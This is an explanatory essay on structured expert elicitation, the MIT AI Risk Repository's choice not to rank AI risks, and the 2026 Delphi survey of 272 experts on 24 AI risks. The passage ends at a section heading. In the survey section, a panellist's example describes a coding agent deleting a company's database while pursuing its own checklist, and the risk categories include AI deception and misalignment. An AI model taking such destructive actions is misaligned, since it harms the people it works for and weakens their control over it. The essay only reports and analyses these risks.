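# Expert elicitation of AI risk estimates and the case for leaving risk prioritisation to neutral evaluators

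## What is expert elicitation, and what does ranking AI risks involve?

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting judgements, usually probabilities, from people with relevant knowledge when data are scarce. Nuclear safety analysts, food regulators, health economists and conservation biologists have long used it. Researchers now also use it to estimate the harm AI may cause, including fraud, discrimination, new weapons and the loss of human control.

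In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a guide for healthcare decisions, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) call expert elicitation "structured" only if it follows a protocol fixed in advance. Simply asking an expert for an opinion does not qualify. They define the result as a probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible value of the unknown quantity is and so records the expert's uncertainty as well as their best guess.

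### Risk, expected harm and prioritisation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework for organisations that build or use AI. One chapter, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), defines risk as a composite of two things, the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. The usual way to combine them is expected harm. List the possible outcomes, multiply the probability of each (p) by the harm it would do (h), and add up the results:

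Expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

The outcomes must not overlap and must cover every possibility, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

A change of one percentage point in a probability that nobody can check against a long record can reverse a ranking of risks by expected harm. In an invented example covering a single year, AI-assisted fraud costs $1 billion with probability 0.9 and $3 billion with probability 0.1, so its expected harm is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = $1.2 billion. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid costs nothing with probability 0.98 and $100 billion with probability 0.02, so its expected harm is $2 billion. The grid attack ranks first, even though it would most likely cost nothing. If the experts had put the probability of the $100 billion loss at 0.01 instead, the attack's expected harm would be $1 billion and fraud would rank first.

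Some analysts split the probability into parts that are easier to think about. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply how often someone sets a harmful chain of events in motion by the probability that the chain runs to its end and by the harm if it does. If there are ten attempted attacks on the grid a year, each with a 1 in 500 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is again $2 billion a year.

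Prioritisation is the further step of deciding which risks get attention and resources first. It requires value judgements as well as estimates of harm. Two people may accept the same estimates and still disagree, because one of them minds a rare disaster more than a steady loss of the same average size, or because the two losses would fall on different people. Priorities also depend on the cost of reducing each risk. A large risk that no one knows how to reduce may deserve less money than a smaller one with a cheap remedy.

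Organisations cannot easily avoid ranking their risks. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls on them to treat their AI risks in an order based on "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, advises them to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and to spend effort in proportion to expected harm. These are requirements only for organisations that adopt them, and NIST's framework is voluntary. NIST, which is now revising the framework, leaves each organisation to judge which of its risks are highest and how much risk it will tolerate. Somebody also has to rank AI risks for society as a whole, but it is not obvious who should do it.

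### Why data do not settle the order

In some industries, risk estimates rest mostly on the record of past failures. US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,155 aircraft years. Murray and colleagues cite this rule as an example of a numerical threshold. Engineers can work towards such a number because aircraft have flown for a long time and investigators study the crashes.

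Murray and colleagues find little data on realised harm that anyone can tie directly to AI systems. The exception is biological weapons, where the absence of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound on the risk, though a loose one. Thirty years without an attack would be evidence against a yearly probability of 10 per cent, since the chance of seeing no attacks would then be only about 0.04 (0.9³⁰). But it would barely help distinguish a yearly probability of 1 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent. The record also comes from a time when would-be attackers did not have today's AI.

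Because AI changes quickly, incident counts describe past systems, but people want a ranking of risks for the next few years. Tests on new systems only partly solve this problem. NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those in real use, and that measurements early in a system's life may differ from later ones. It also points out that failing to measure a risk does not show whether the risk is high or low.

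The harms also differ in kind. Fraud costs people money, a pathogen kills them, and a flood of false information may erode trust in elections without causing measurable deaths or financial losses. More data would not make these harms comparable, because they have no common unit.

### What a ranking needs

Ranking AI risks requires a list of risks, an estimate of the probability and harm of each, and a way to compare different kinds of harm.

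How a list divides AI risks affects how they rank. If an author splits cyberattacks into four entries but leaves unemployment as one, each kind of cyberattack will look smaller. The AI Risk Repository, an MIT-led database, collects 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorts most of them into 24 categories, which, like any such grouping, could have been drawn differently.

To compare different kinds of harm, researchers usually write a severity scale that describes each level for each type of harm. The scale in the 2026 Delphi study, for example, puts more than 1 million deaths on the same level as more than $100 billion in losses. Taken literally, these thresholds equate one death with $100,000. Saeri and colleagues do not propose that as the price of a life, and they concede that their descriptions at a given level may not be equivalent. But every such scale implies an exchange rate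 between harms, whether or not its designers intended one.

Elicitation should supply only the estimates. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues argue in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that experts in an elicitation should answer scientific questions, not make value judgements. An epidemiologist may know more than other people about how likely an engineered outbreak is, but that knowledge doesn't make them better at weighing deaths against lost liberties.

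### How expert judgement goes wrong

Experts make systematic errors when they put numbers on uncertain things, and most steps in elicitation protocols exist to reduce these errors.

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to be drawn towards the first number that comes to mind. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes an experiment with people on his training courses, about 90 in each of two groups. He asked them for the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales had given their religion as Muslim in the 2011 census, and for the probability that more than 2 million had. The group asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities on both questions, on average, even though that figure carried no information about the true number.

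People can be overconfident when they give ranges. In some studies, subjects were 95 per cent sure that each range they gave contained the true value, but as few as 65 per cent of the ranges did. Part of the reason may be that people do not really distinguish between degrees of near-certainty. When O'Hagan asked a small group how long a taxi ride to Heathrow might take, the first upper limit they gave averaged about 90 minutes, whether he asked them to be 95 per cent sure of it or "almost sure". This matters for AI risk, where a lot depends on whether the probability of a disaster is 5 per cent or 1 per cent.

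Two other errors matter when designing a questionnaire on risk. People judge an event more probable if examples come easily to mind (availability), so they overestimate the risk of plane crashes relative to car crashes. They also tend to spread probability too evenly among categories, so the number of categories affects their answers. In another of O'Hagan's small experiments, one group gave an average probability of 7.7 per cent to China winning fewer than 60 medals at the next summer Olympics. Another group, which saw the same range split into two categories, gave the two a combined 10.4 per cent. A severity scale with a separate box for catastrophe may have a similar effect.

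Groups also introduce errors of their own, because junior members defer to senior ones and confident talkers sway the others. Dalkey (1969) wrote in *The Delphi Method*, "There is very little correlation between pressure of speech and knowledge." Groups that aim for agreement also tend to become overconfident, which psychologists call groupthink.

### Ways of asking

In a **one-off survey**, researchers send questions to a list of experts, collect one private answer from each and report the average or the median (the middle answer). Since the respondents never meet, nobody can dominate. Dalkey explains that the median is also always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. If the truth lies above the median, every answer below the median is further off, and vice versa. But a survey does little to stop the wording of a question from anchoring the answers, and a respondent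 who misreads a question never finds out.

RAND, the American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s for military questions. *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, from heise online, describes an early trial in which Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first, and from 167 to 360 after further rounds. The work was secret at the time, and Dalkey and Helmer (1963) first described the method openly in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*.

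The steps have changed little. Panellists answer a questionnaire anonymously, the organisers send back a summary of the group's answers and often the reasons for them, and the panellists answer again. The organisers then combine the final answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of the group's must defend or reconsider it. Anonymity and controlled feedback let panellists learn from each other without the pressure of a meeting.

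RAND tested the idea in 1968 on groups of 11 to 30 university students, who gave some 13,000 answers to about 350 general-knowledge questions. Face-to-face discussion made the group's estimate worse more often than better, while anonymous feedback improved it more often than not. This is evidence for the procedure, but students answering general-knowledge questions are very different from specialists forecasting the future. Agreement also does not show that an estimate is accurate. The bomb estimates converged, but no one has been able to check them.

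The **IDEA protocol** (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) arose from the Australian government's need for better biosecurity decisions, and it adds a proper discussion to the Delphi method. Experts first study the questions and answer privately. For the probability of an event, each gives the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, and then a best guess, because starting with the best guess would anchor them and make the range too narrow. A facilitator shows everyone the answers and leads a discussion, in which the experts compare evidence and find where they have interpreted a question differently. They then answer again in private, and an analyst combines the second answers mathematically. Hemming and colleagues stress that the discussion does not aim at consensus, and they advise organisers to hold back background data until after the first round so that experts do not anchor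 on it.

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley first developed the **Sheffield method (SHELF)** in 2008, according to O'Hagan's page on *SHELF*. It brings a small group, ideally four to eight people, into one room. Before the meeting, the organisers compile a dossier that keeps all the evidence in view, which counters availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. Each expert first writes down a range outside which the true value would be very surprising, because thinking about extremes first counters overconfidence. They then add a median and quartiles, which together divide the possibilities into four equally likely parts. The facilitator reveals the answers, and the experts debate their differences before agreeing on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them. Dominant members can still sway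 the group, so much depends on how well the facilitator draws out the quiet members and restrains the loud ones.

**Cooke's classical model**, developed by Roger Cooke at Delft University of Technology, tests how well experts estimate. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers "seed" questions from the same field whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. In one study of antibiotic resistance that Soares and colleagues describe, the ten seed questions concerned resistance rates in past years. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that every expert receives a score for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes, and another for information, which rewards narrow ranges. Together, the two scores determine how much weight the expert's answers get in the final result. An expert whose 95 per cent ranges contain the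 true answer to only 13 of 20 questions, when 19 would be right, loses influence. The model therefore guards against overconfidence more directly than the other methods do, but only if good seed questions exist, and it is hard to say what those would be for a type of catastrophe that has never happened.

In a **forecasting tournament**, many people forecast the same events, each with a deadline and a clear test of whether it happened, and the organisers score them afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. If an event happens, someone who gave it an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 and someone who gave it 30 per cent scores 0.49. Forecasters minimise their expected score by stating what they actually believe. Scores over many questions expose overconfidence and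 show who forecasts well, whatever their title. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began a large tournament in 2011, and later tournaments have included questions about AI and human extinction, though forecasts of extinction by 2100 can't be scored in time to be useful.

No one yet knows which protocol gives the most accurate answers. O'Hagan explains that a fair test would randomly assign large numbers of real experts to different protocols and ask them many questions whose answers later became known. Researchers have regarded such a test as impractical, so for now they choose protocols largely on practical grounds. Soares and colleagues suggest a modified Delphi or IDEA protocol when political acceptance requires a large number of experts. Either fits AI risk better than an eight-person workshop.

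## Why do some researchers decline to rank AI risks themselves?

In August 2024 a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of 777 risks, without saying which were worst. The team published a ranking 22 months later, in the 2026 Delphi study, but based it on the answers of 272 experts. By then the team had read dozens of overviews of AI risk, far more than most users of the catalogue, and could have offered its own ranking.

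### How the team built the catalogue

The repository began as a tool for another project. Peter Slattery, who led the work, and Neil Thompson, who directs the research group MIT FutureTech, wanted to know how organisations respond to AI risks, but they could not find the complete checklist they needed. In VentureBeat's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks*, Slattery compares the existing classifications to "pieces of a jigsaw puzzle", each useful but incomplete. The classifications also used the same words for different things. In one, "privacy" meant that a model might leak its training data, and in another it meant freedom from government surveillance.

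In April 2024 the team searched an academic database and several sites where researchers post papers before peer review, and found more than 17,000 records. Two researchers screened them with software that learns from a reader's decisions which paper to show next, and stopped after 50 irrelevant records in a row. The software's first model put one of four papers that the team already knew to be essential several thousand places down the queue, so the researchers switched to a second model, which showed it almost at once.

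To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks and apply to more than one industry and place. The team excluded documents that were not in English or dealt with only one category of risk. Forty-three documents qualified. For each risk, one researcher copied out the original wording, and another sorted the risk in two ways.

One taxonomy sorts risks by cause, based on whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether they do so intentionally, and whether this happens before or after the system's release. For example, when someone uses a chatbot to write fake political news, the cause is human, intentional and after release. The other taxonomy sorts risks by domain, such as "privacy and security" or "misinformation", with narrower categories inside each. For both, the team tried an existing taxonomy on a sample of risks and changed whatever did not fit. The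 team adapted the domains from a 2022 list of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind. That list had six areas and no obvious place for an AI system that pursues its own goals. The team added a seventh, for failures and dangers of the systems themselves.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) originally listed 777 risks from 43 frameworks. By March 2026, the database had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). The team also added a 24th subcategory, for risks that arise when several AI systems interact. The team says the database does not convey how likely or harmful any of the risks is.

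### Why counting mentions does not work

How often a risk comes up in the catalogue does not necessarily show how it ranks against the others. In the 2024 version, 63 per cent of the frameworks mentioned unfair discrimination and 61 per cent mentioned breaches of privacy, according to the launch announcement by MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory. Only 12 per cent mentioned competitive dynamics, meaning races between companies or states that push them to release unsafe systems.

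The 2026 panel gave competitive dynamics, dangerous AI capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks the same average severity, and it rated no risk higher. But when the team counted how many of the 65 documents then in the catalogue mentioned each risk, the shares varied almost threefold, from 21 per cent for competitive dynamics and 25 per cent for dangerous capabilities to 57 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. The panel may be wrong about severity, but there are good reasons to distrust the counts even if it is.

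Authors copy and extend each other's work. Two of the Google DeepMind taxonomies, from 2021 and 2022, cover exactly the same 13 categories, but the catalogue counts them as two documents. Authors also divide their subjects differently, so a paper that distinguishes five ways of leaking data adds five risks to the database, even though another paper's entry for the whole "AI race" counts as one. And they write about current systems. In the 65-document version, 35 documents specified a type of AI, and 20 of those were about large language models or generative AI. A race between developers is not a property of a language model, which is probably one reason such lists leave it out.

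The rules for including papers also affect the counts. Researchers have written a great deal about discrimination by algorithms, but a paper on that subject alone does not qualify, however alarming its findings. The percentages therefore show what researchers writing broad overviews thought to include.

The figures are easy to misread even as a record of mentions. MIT CSAIL reported that the frameworks presented 65 per cent of the risks as arising after a system's release and 10 per cent during its development. Williams and Mulligan (2024), in *AI could go wrong*, an issue of MIT Technology Review's newsletter, took this to mean that people had spotted only 10 per cent of the risks before release, although the database does not record when anyone spotted a risk.

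Slattery did not treat the counts as a guide to importance. In an interview, *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024), he says he was surprised that so few frameworks mentioned competitive dynamics, the loss of a shared sense of reality, or the welfare of AI systems. He presumably thought these deserved more attention. The team also warns users that a risk's inclusion in the catalogue does not mean the team considers it significant.

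### What the team has said about not ranking

Slattery told MIT Technology Review at the launch that he wanted the database to be comprehensive and neutral, and by neutral he meant "to take everything as presented and be very transparent about that" (Williams and Mulligan). This reason explains why the team did not rewrite or drop risks it found unconvincing, but not quite why it could not have put its own ratings in a separate, clearly labelled column.

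When four experts and prospective users reviewed a draft classification of risks by cause, one suggested adding severity and probability because both matter so much to policy. The team agreed that this was worth doing but left it for later work. The team has also said that it is cataloguing risks without arguing that some matter more than others, and that the repository cannot settle disagreements about which risks should come first.

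The team did plan for others to rank AI risks. In the launch announcement, MIT CSAIL said that the next phase would involve experts "evaluating and prioritizing the risks within the repository", and ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* specified that these experts would be external. The team would then read the public documents of AI developers and other large companies to see whether the companies responded to risks in proportion to the experts' concerns. Thompson said at the time that the team would want to notice if everyone concentrated on one risk and overlooked others of similar importance. That required a measure of importance independent of how much attention each risk was already getting.

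### The argument in full

These remarks and plans fall short of a full argument for leaving the ranking to others. The one below is a reconstruction, which also draws on the reasons that Saeri and colleagues later gave for the design of the Delphi study. It has four premises:

1. No small team is expert in all 24 categories of risk.
2. If the people who compile the catalogue also ranked the risks, their ranking would colour the catalogue.
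3. People who worry about different risks should all find their concerns treated fairly.
4. A large panel's verdict carries more authority than one team's.

A small team clearly lacks the necessary expertise. The five core members of the Delphi study team were Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham, Michael Noetel, Slattery and Thompson. Judging by the biographies in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us*, their backgrounds are mainly in psychology, information systems, economics, public policy and research methods. Those backgrounds prepare them well to run a survey, but not to estimate how likely an AI-designed pathogen is. Saeri and colleagues give a similar reason for choosing specialists over generalist forecasters, who in their view lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart.

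The panellists were not experts in all 24 categories either. Each rated severity only in the areas they said they knew. A fraud specialist can say how bad AI-assisted fraud may get, and a weapons specialist can do the same for weapons, but neither has any special skill in comparing the two. The final order comes largely from putting different groups' answers on a common scale. The researchers' lack of expertise is therefore a good reason to ask specialists about each risk, but a weaker reason to have them, rather than well-read generalists, decide the order.

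The worry that ranking risks would bias the catalogue comes closest to what Slattery said. Sorting risks takes judgement, because many authors describe them vaguely. A sentence about an AI system that deceives its users might belong under false information, dangerous capabilities or AI that pursues its own goals. A researcher who has publicly named one of these as the greatest danger may unintentionally put more of the doubtful cases in that category. Only one person sorted each entry, so there was no second, independent sorting to reveal such a bias. Outsiders, whom the team relies on to suggest documents it has missed, might also start to read the whole catalogue as support for the ranking.

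No one knows how large this effect would be, and there are simpler protections against it. The team could have finished the sorting before anyone ranked anything, or given the two jobs to different people. But all five core members of the Delphi study also co-wrote the repository paper. They left the severity ratings to the panel, but the same people still handled both the catalogue and the survey, and it is debatable whether delegating the ratings frees an organiser from bias. The catalogue itself also required judgement. Someone had to decide to give AI systems' own failures a separate domain, and ITPro reports that the team listed its own bias among the reasons the database might be missing some risks.

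Fair treatment of different concerns matters in AI risk research because the field has long had rival camps. Some researchers study harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and others study catastrophes that have not happened. Members of each camp have accused the other of drawing attention away from the real problem. Slattery told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that one of his aims was to help people working on AI risks see where their efforts overlap and where they fail to connect. A catalogue that ranked the risks would have been less useful for this, since many of its intended readers might have dismissed it.

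An unranked list is not neutral on every question, though, because it gives each category one line. Someone who believes that one of the 24 outweighs all the others together would find that seriously misleading. If a panel does the ranking instead, somebody's concern will still come last, and a concern can fare worse with a panel than on a list. The welfare of AI systems, for example, has its own category in the repository, although only 2 per cent of the frameworks mentioned it in 2024. The Delphi study's severity scale had no entry for harm to AI systems, and panellists struggled to apply it. Saeri and colleagues left the results for this risk out of their figures and warned readers not to conclude from its low ratings that it is unimportant.

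The team had a practical need for authority because it was going to tell companies whether they were neglecting serious risks, and a company could easily have dismissed the private opinion of five academics. A presentation for NIST shows how a panel helps. In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Thompson describes the participants before he gives any results. They included the lead author of NIST's own AI risk framework, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors at well-known universities and policymakers from national governments. He then presents the top three risks, followed by preliminary findings on how companies in each sector are responding.

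This shows why a panel's ranking persuades people, but not whether it is right. A ranking can also make experts seem to agree more than they do. The website of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the team's umbrella project, invites visitors to read the "expert consensus" on which risks will do the most severe harm. But Saeri and colleagues did not apply their test for consensus to the severity ratings, because panellists had given those as spreads of probability instead of single scores. They report that the experts diverged sharply on how likely catastrophe was. Readers may not think to question a claimed consensus as they would one team's opinion.

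### The case for ranking openly

On the day the catalogue launched, Anka Reuel, then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University, praised its thoroughness but told MIT Technology Review that "making people aware of all the risks is not the main problem anymore". She was asking what people should do about the risks more than how to rank them, but an organisation that cannot deal with 777 risks at once needs to know where to start. Reuel later took part in the Delphi study.

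The delay left the most comprehensive catalogue of AI risks without its team's guidance on severity for 22 months, while governments and companies went on making decisions. Without a ranking, people rely on the latest scandal, whatever their staff happen to know about, or how often each risk is mentioned. Williams and Mulligan, for example, presented the most frequently mentioned risks as the most common ones. A rough and openly provisional ranking by the team in August 2024 would probably have been a better guide than any of these. Readers might at least have learned from it that competitive dynamics mattered more than their 12 per cent mention rate suggested.

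People who have read about every risk may also compare risks better than specialists do. Specialists often choose a field because it worries them, then spend years among colleagues who share the worry. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panellists may have been especially concerned about the areas they rated. The cataloguers were less tied to any one category, but they had read mostly lists. Most of the documents did not define "risk", and most did not review the evidence systematically. Someone who has read 74 lists of dangers knows what people fear but may know little about how likely those dangers are. The team's broad reading would have helped it spot omissions and double counting more than it would have helped it estimate probabilities.

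A signed ranking is also useful because other people can argue with it, even if its author knows no more than anyone else. If a researcher ranks attacks on power grids above fraud and states the probability she relied on, a critic who thinks it should be half as high can see exactly where they disagree and how that affects the ranking. Nobody has to defend a panel's average. The Delphi study did collect panellists' reasons, but each reason explains one person's answer rather than the average.

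Some writers do rank risks openly, though usually on broader questions than the order of the 24 AI risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He presented these as his own judgements, accurate only to the order of magnitude, and critics have disputed them since. The careers charity 80,000 Hours ranks world problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how easily people can make progress on them, to show readers where their work would do the most good. It has long placed AI systems that seek power at or near the top. AI companies also rank risks in effect when they choose which ones to address. The early safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind covered only a few types.

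The MIT team could have surveyed a panel and also given its own opinion. Its members could have written down their personal rankings, with reasons, before seeing any of the panel's answers, and published them separately from the catalogue after the survey. Readers would then have known what the organisers believed when they designed the questions, and whether the 272 experts had told them anything new.

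## What did the 2026 survey of 272 experts do, and what did it find?

Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 people in 37 countries how much harm each of 24 AI risks might do by 2030, who would suffer most and who should deal with it. On average, the panellists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm. Interpreting that figure requires knowing who rated each risk and what they counted as a catastrophe.

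### Who took part

The team emailed people from a database it had compiled from conferences, publications and professional referrals, and asked panellists to nominate colleagues. It also published a self-nomination form and approached people through professional networks. It could track responses only to the emails and colleague nominations, through which it invited 826 people, and 163 of them (20 per cent) completed the survey. If all 163 are among the 272 panellists, about two in five panellists came through the public form or professional networks, and no one knows how many other people saw those requests and did not respond.

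Panellists needed either two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory, government agency or think tank, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Nearly all (269) had the work experience, and 228 met both conditions. Most were men, and most came from Europe or North America. The entry conditions ensured that panellists knew the subject, but not that they could estimate probabilities well.

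Panellists rated severity only in the areas they said they knew, so no severity estimate comes from all 272. On average, they picked eight of the 24 risks. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems. Participation also fell over time, with 214 panellists (79 per cent) completing all three rounds.

### What the panellists estimated

For each risk, a panellist divided 100 points among five levels of harm. Putting 15 points on a level meant giving a 15 per cent probability that the harm over the next five years would fall there. The team defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

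| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
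| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The team adapted the scale from earlier ones by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, and by Simon Mylius, a researcher at MIT FutureTech. Six experts then tried out the survey while describing their thoughts aloud. In the version they tested, catastrophic losses began at $10 billion. The team raised this to $100 billion, partly because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but it left the severe level ending at $10 billion. The scale therefore has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one panellist asked where to put them. Anyone who expected a $50 billion loss had to rate it as either severe or catastrophic.

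The lower harm levels are set very low for a question about the whole world over five years. The same panellist pointed out that if generative AI puts 200 graphic designers on $50,000 out of work for a year, the harm counts as substantial, even if everyone else benefits. If a million software engineers on $100,000 lose a year's pay, it counts as catastrophic, and that could happen in a future that goes well for most people. This is a good objection, because the survey did not tell panellists to subtract AI's benefits from its harms.

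The catastrophic level also covers very different events, from human extinction to a financial loss of $100 billion, so the reported probabilities are not forecasts of extinction, or even of a million deaths. One panellist calculated that this loss, spread over five years, comes to $20 billion a year, and argued that AI-assisted scams had already passed that threshold. Someone who reasons this way can put most of their points on "catastrophic" without expecting any sudden disaster, while a panellist rating another risk may be thinking of an engineered pandemic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that panellists may have imagined different routes to the same level.

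Panellists divided their points for each risk twice, once under each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The team did not specify these efforts because it feared that a specific budget or policy would anchor the answers. As a result, panellists interpreted the scenario differently. One imagined mandatory tests before release and limits on computing power, while another assumed that much of the benefit would come from slowing AI progress.

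### One panellist's three rounds

Imagine a panellist who studies misalignment, the risk that AI systems will pursue goals in conflict with human ones. In September she reads the definition and, for business as usual, puts 5 points on negligible harm, 10 on minor, 40 on substantial, 30 on severe and 15 on catastrophic. Her mean severity is the average of the level numbers, weighted by her probabilities:

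0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.4

She does the same for pragmatic mitigations, moves some points to lower levels, and explains her reasons in a comment box if she wishes.

In October the panellist gets the survey back with her answers already filled in. She also sees histograms of everyone's ratings and her colleagues' anonymous comments, with a language model's summary above the comments. The study's supplement reproduces a summary that panellists saw for this risk in the third round. It begins with the views of colleagues who expect substantial to severe harm. One of them predicts that by 2030 the most advanced models will complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own, which would let them carry out sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The summary then reports doubts that pragmatic measures would help much, and ends with the view that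 AI has no goals of its own and merely reflects human values. The panellist can read the 12 comments below it in full, then change her ratings or leave them alone. In November she repeats the process with the second-round results in front of her.

Some real panellists changed their minds after reading other people's comments. One had rated schools and universities minimally vulnerable to risks from several AI systems interacting, and changed this to "highly vulnerable". Another revised their ratings for competitive dynamics after concluding that corner-cutting under competitive pressure could underlie many severe harms. A third, who thought false information made every type of organisation at least highly vulnerable, kept that view while admitting that it might not be the consensus. Another disputed the AI-written summary's point about goals, arguing that a coding agent that deletes a company's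 database while working through its own checklist is pursuing a goal in the sense that matters.

A summary can influence people by what it puts first or leaves out, although here panellists could check it against the original comments. Saeri and colleagues give no figures for how far the ratings moved between rounds, so it is hard to tell whether the discussion improved the estimates, pulled people towards the majority or made little difference. Filling in panellists' earlier answers saved them time, but it also made it easiest to leave those answers unchanged.

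### Which risks came out as most severe

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. For each risk, it lists how many panellists claimed to know the area and the average probability they gave to catastrophic harm, without and with pragmatic mitigations.

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Catastrophic harm, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophic harm, pragmatic mitigations |
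|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

The mean severities are too close together to establish an order among the five. They are also averages of level numbers, not of the harm itself, so they differ from expected harm in the usual sense. The team calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws imaginary panels from the real answers and averages each one. The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different set of similar panellists, but not how far the panellists as a group may be from the truth.

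The 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities is the average probability that panellists gave to catastrophic harm from such capabilities. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) includes the claim "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities", which mistakes the average for a share of experts and catastrophic harm from the capabilities for their appearance. On the project's own website, MIT's *Severity Rankings* also invites readers to mistake the average for a share of experts, because it describes the bars in its chart as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". An average of about 21.5 per cent could mean that nearly everyone said 20 per cent, or that five in six panellists said 10 per cent and the rest said 80.

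Most experts' mean severity was near "substantial", but their probabilities of catastrophe differed widely. One gave governance failure a 40 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm because they thought it leads to racing and unsafe releases. Another gave the loss of human agency a 10 per cent chance. For discrimination, a third put 70 points on substantial harm, 30 on severe harm and none on catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, than about risks like cybercrime, where experts can start from past losses.

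### What the five risks cover

Some of the five overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems can do, including deception, weapons design and hacking, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a system's own goals. If AI helps someone make a biological weapon, the harm fits both. One panellist cited deaths from AI-assisted drones in Ukraine to support a high rating for dangerous capabilities, but by the study's definitions those deaths belong at least as much under weapons.

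Competitive dynamics is more a cause of other risks than a separate harm. Slattery calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. If a company rushes out an unsafe model and criminals use it to shut down hospitals, panellists could reasonably count the damage under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. The high rating for competitive dynamics may therefore reflect harms that also raised the ratings of other risks. It could still be important, since removing a shared cause might prevent several harms at once.

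False information is probably the most misunderstood of the five risks. In the study, it means falsehoods that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently, such as a chatbot's wrong medical advice. Deliberate campaigns belong to a separate category, disinformation and influence. An earlier summary by MIT Sloan, the university's business school, calls the fifth risk "sophisticated false information", which suggests deliberate deception. Some panellists also cited deliberate deception, including scams and propaganda that keeps governments in power, to explain their ratings for inadvertent falsehoods. Some of the severity they gave to false information therefore probably belongs to fraud and disinformation.

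The reasons for the other high ratings were often concrete. Slattery explains in Burnham's article that most infrastructure runs on software and that coding and hacking are among AI's fastest-improving skills. One panellist, discussing power centralisation, noted that ten companies, most of them now AI companies, made up 38 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The panellist doubted that small policy changes could reverse this. Another compared AI developers with car and chemical manufacturers that had sold products they knew were dangerous.

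### Eighteen risks above 10 per cent

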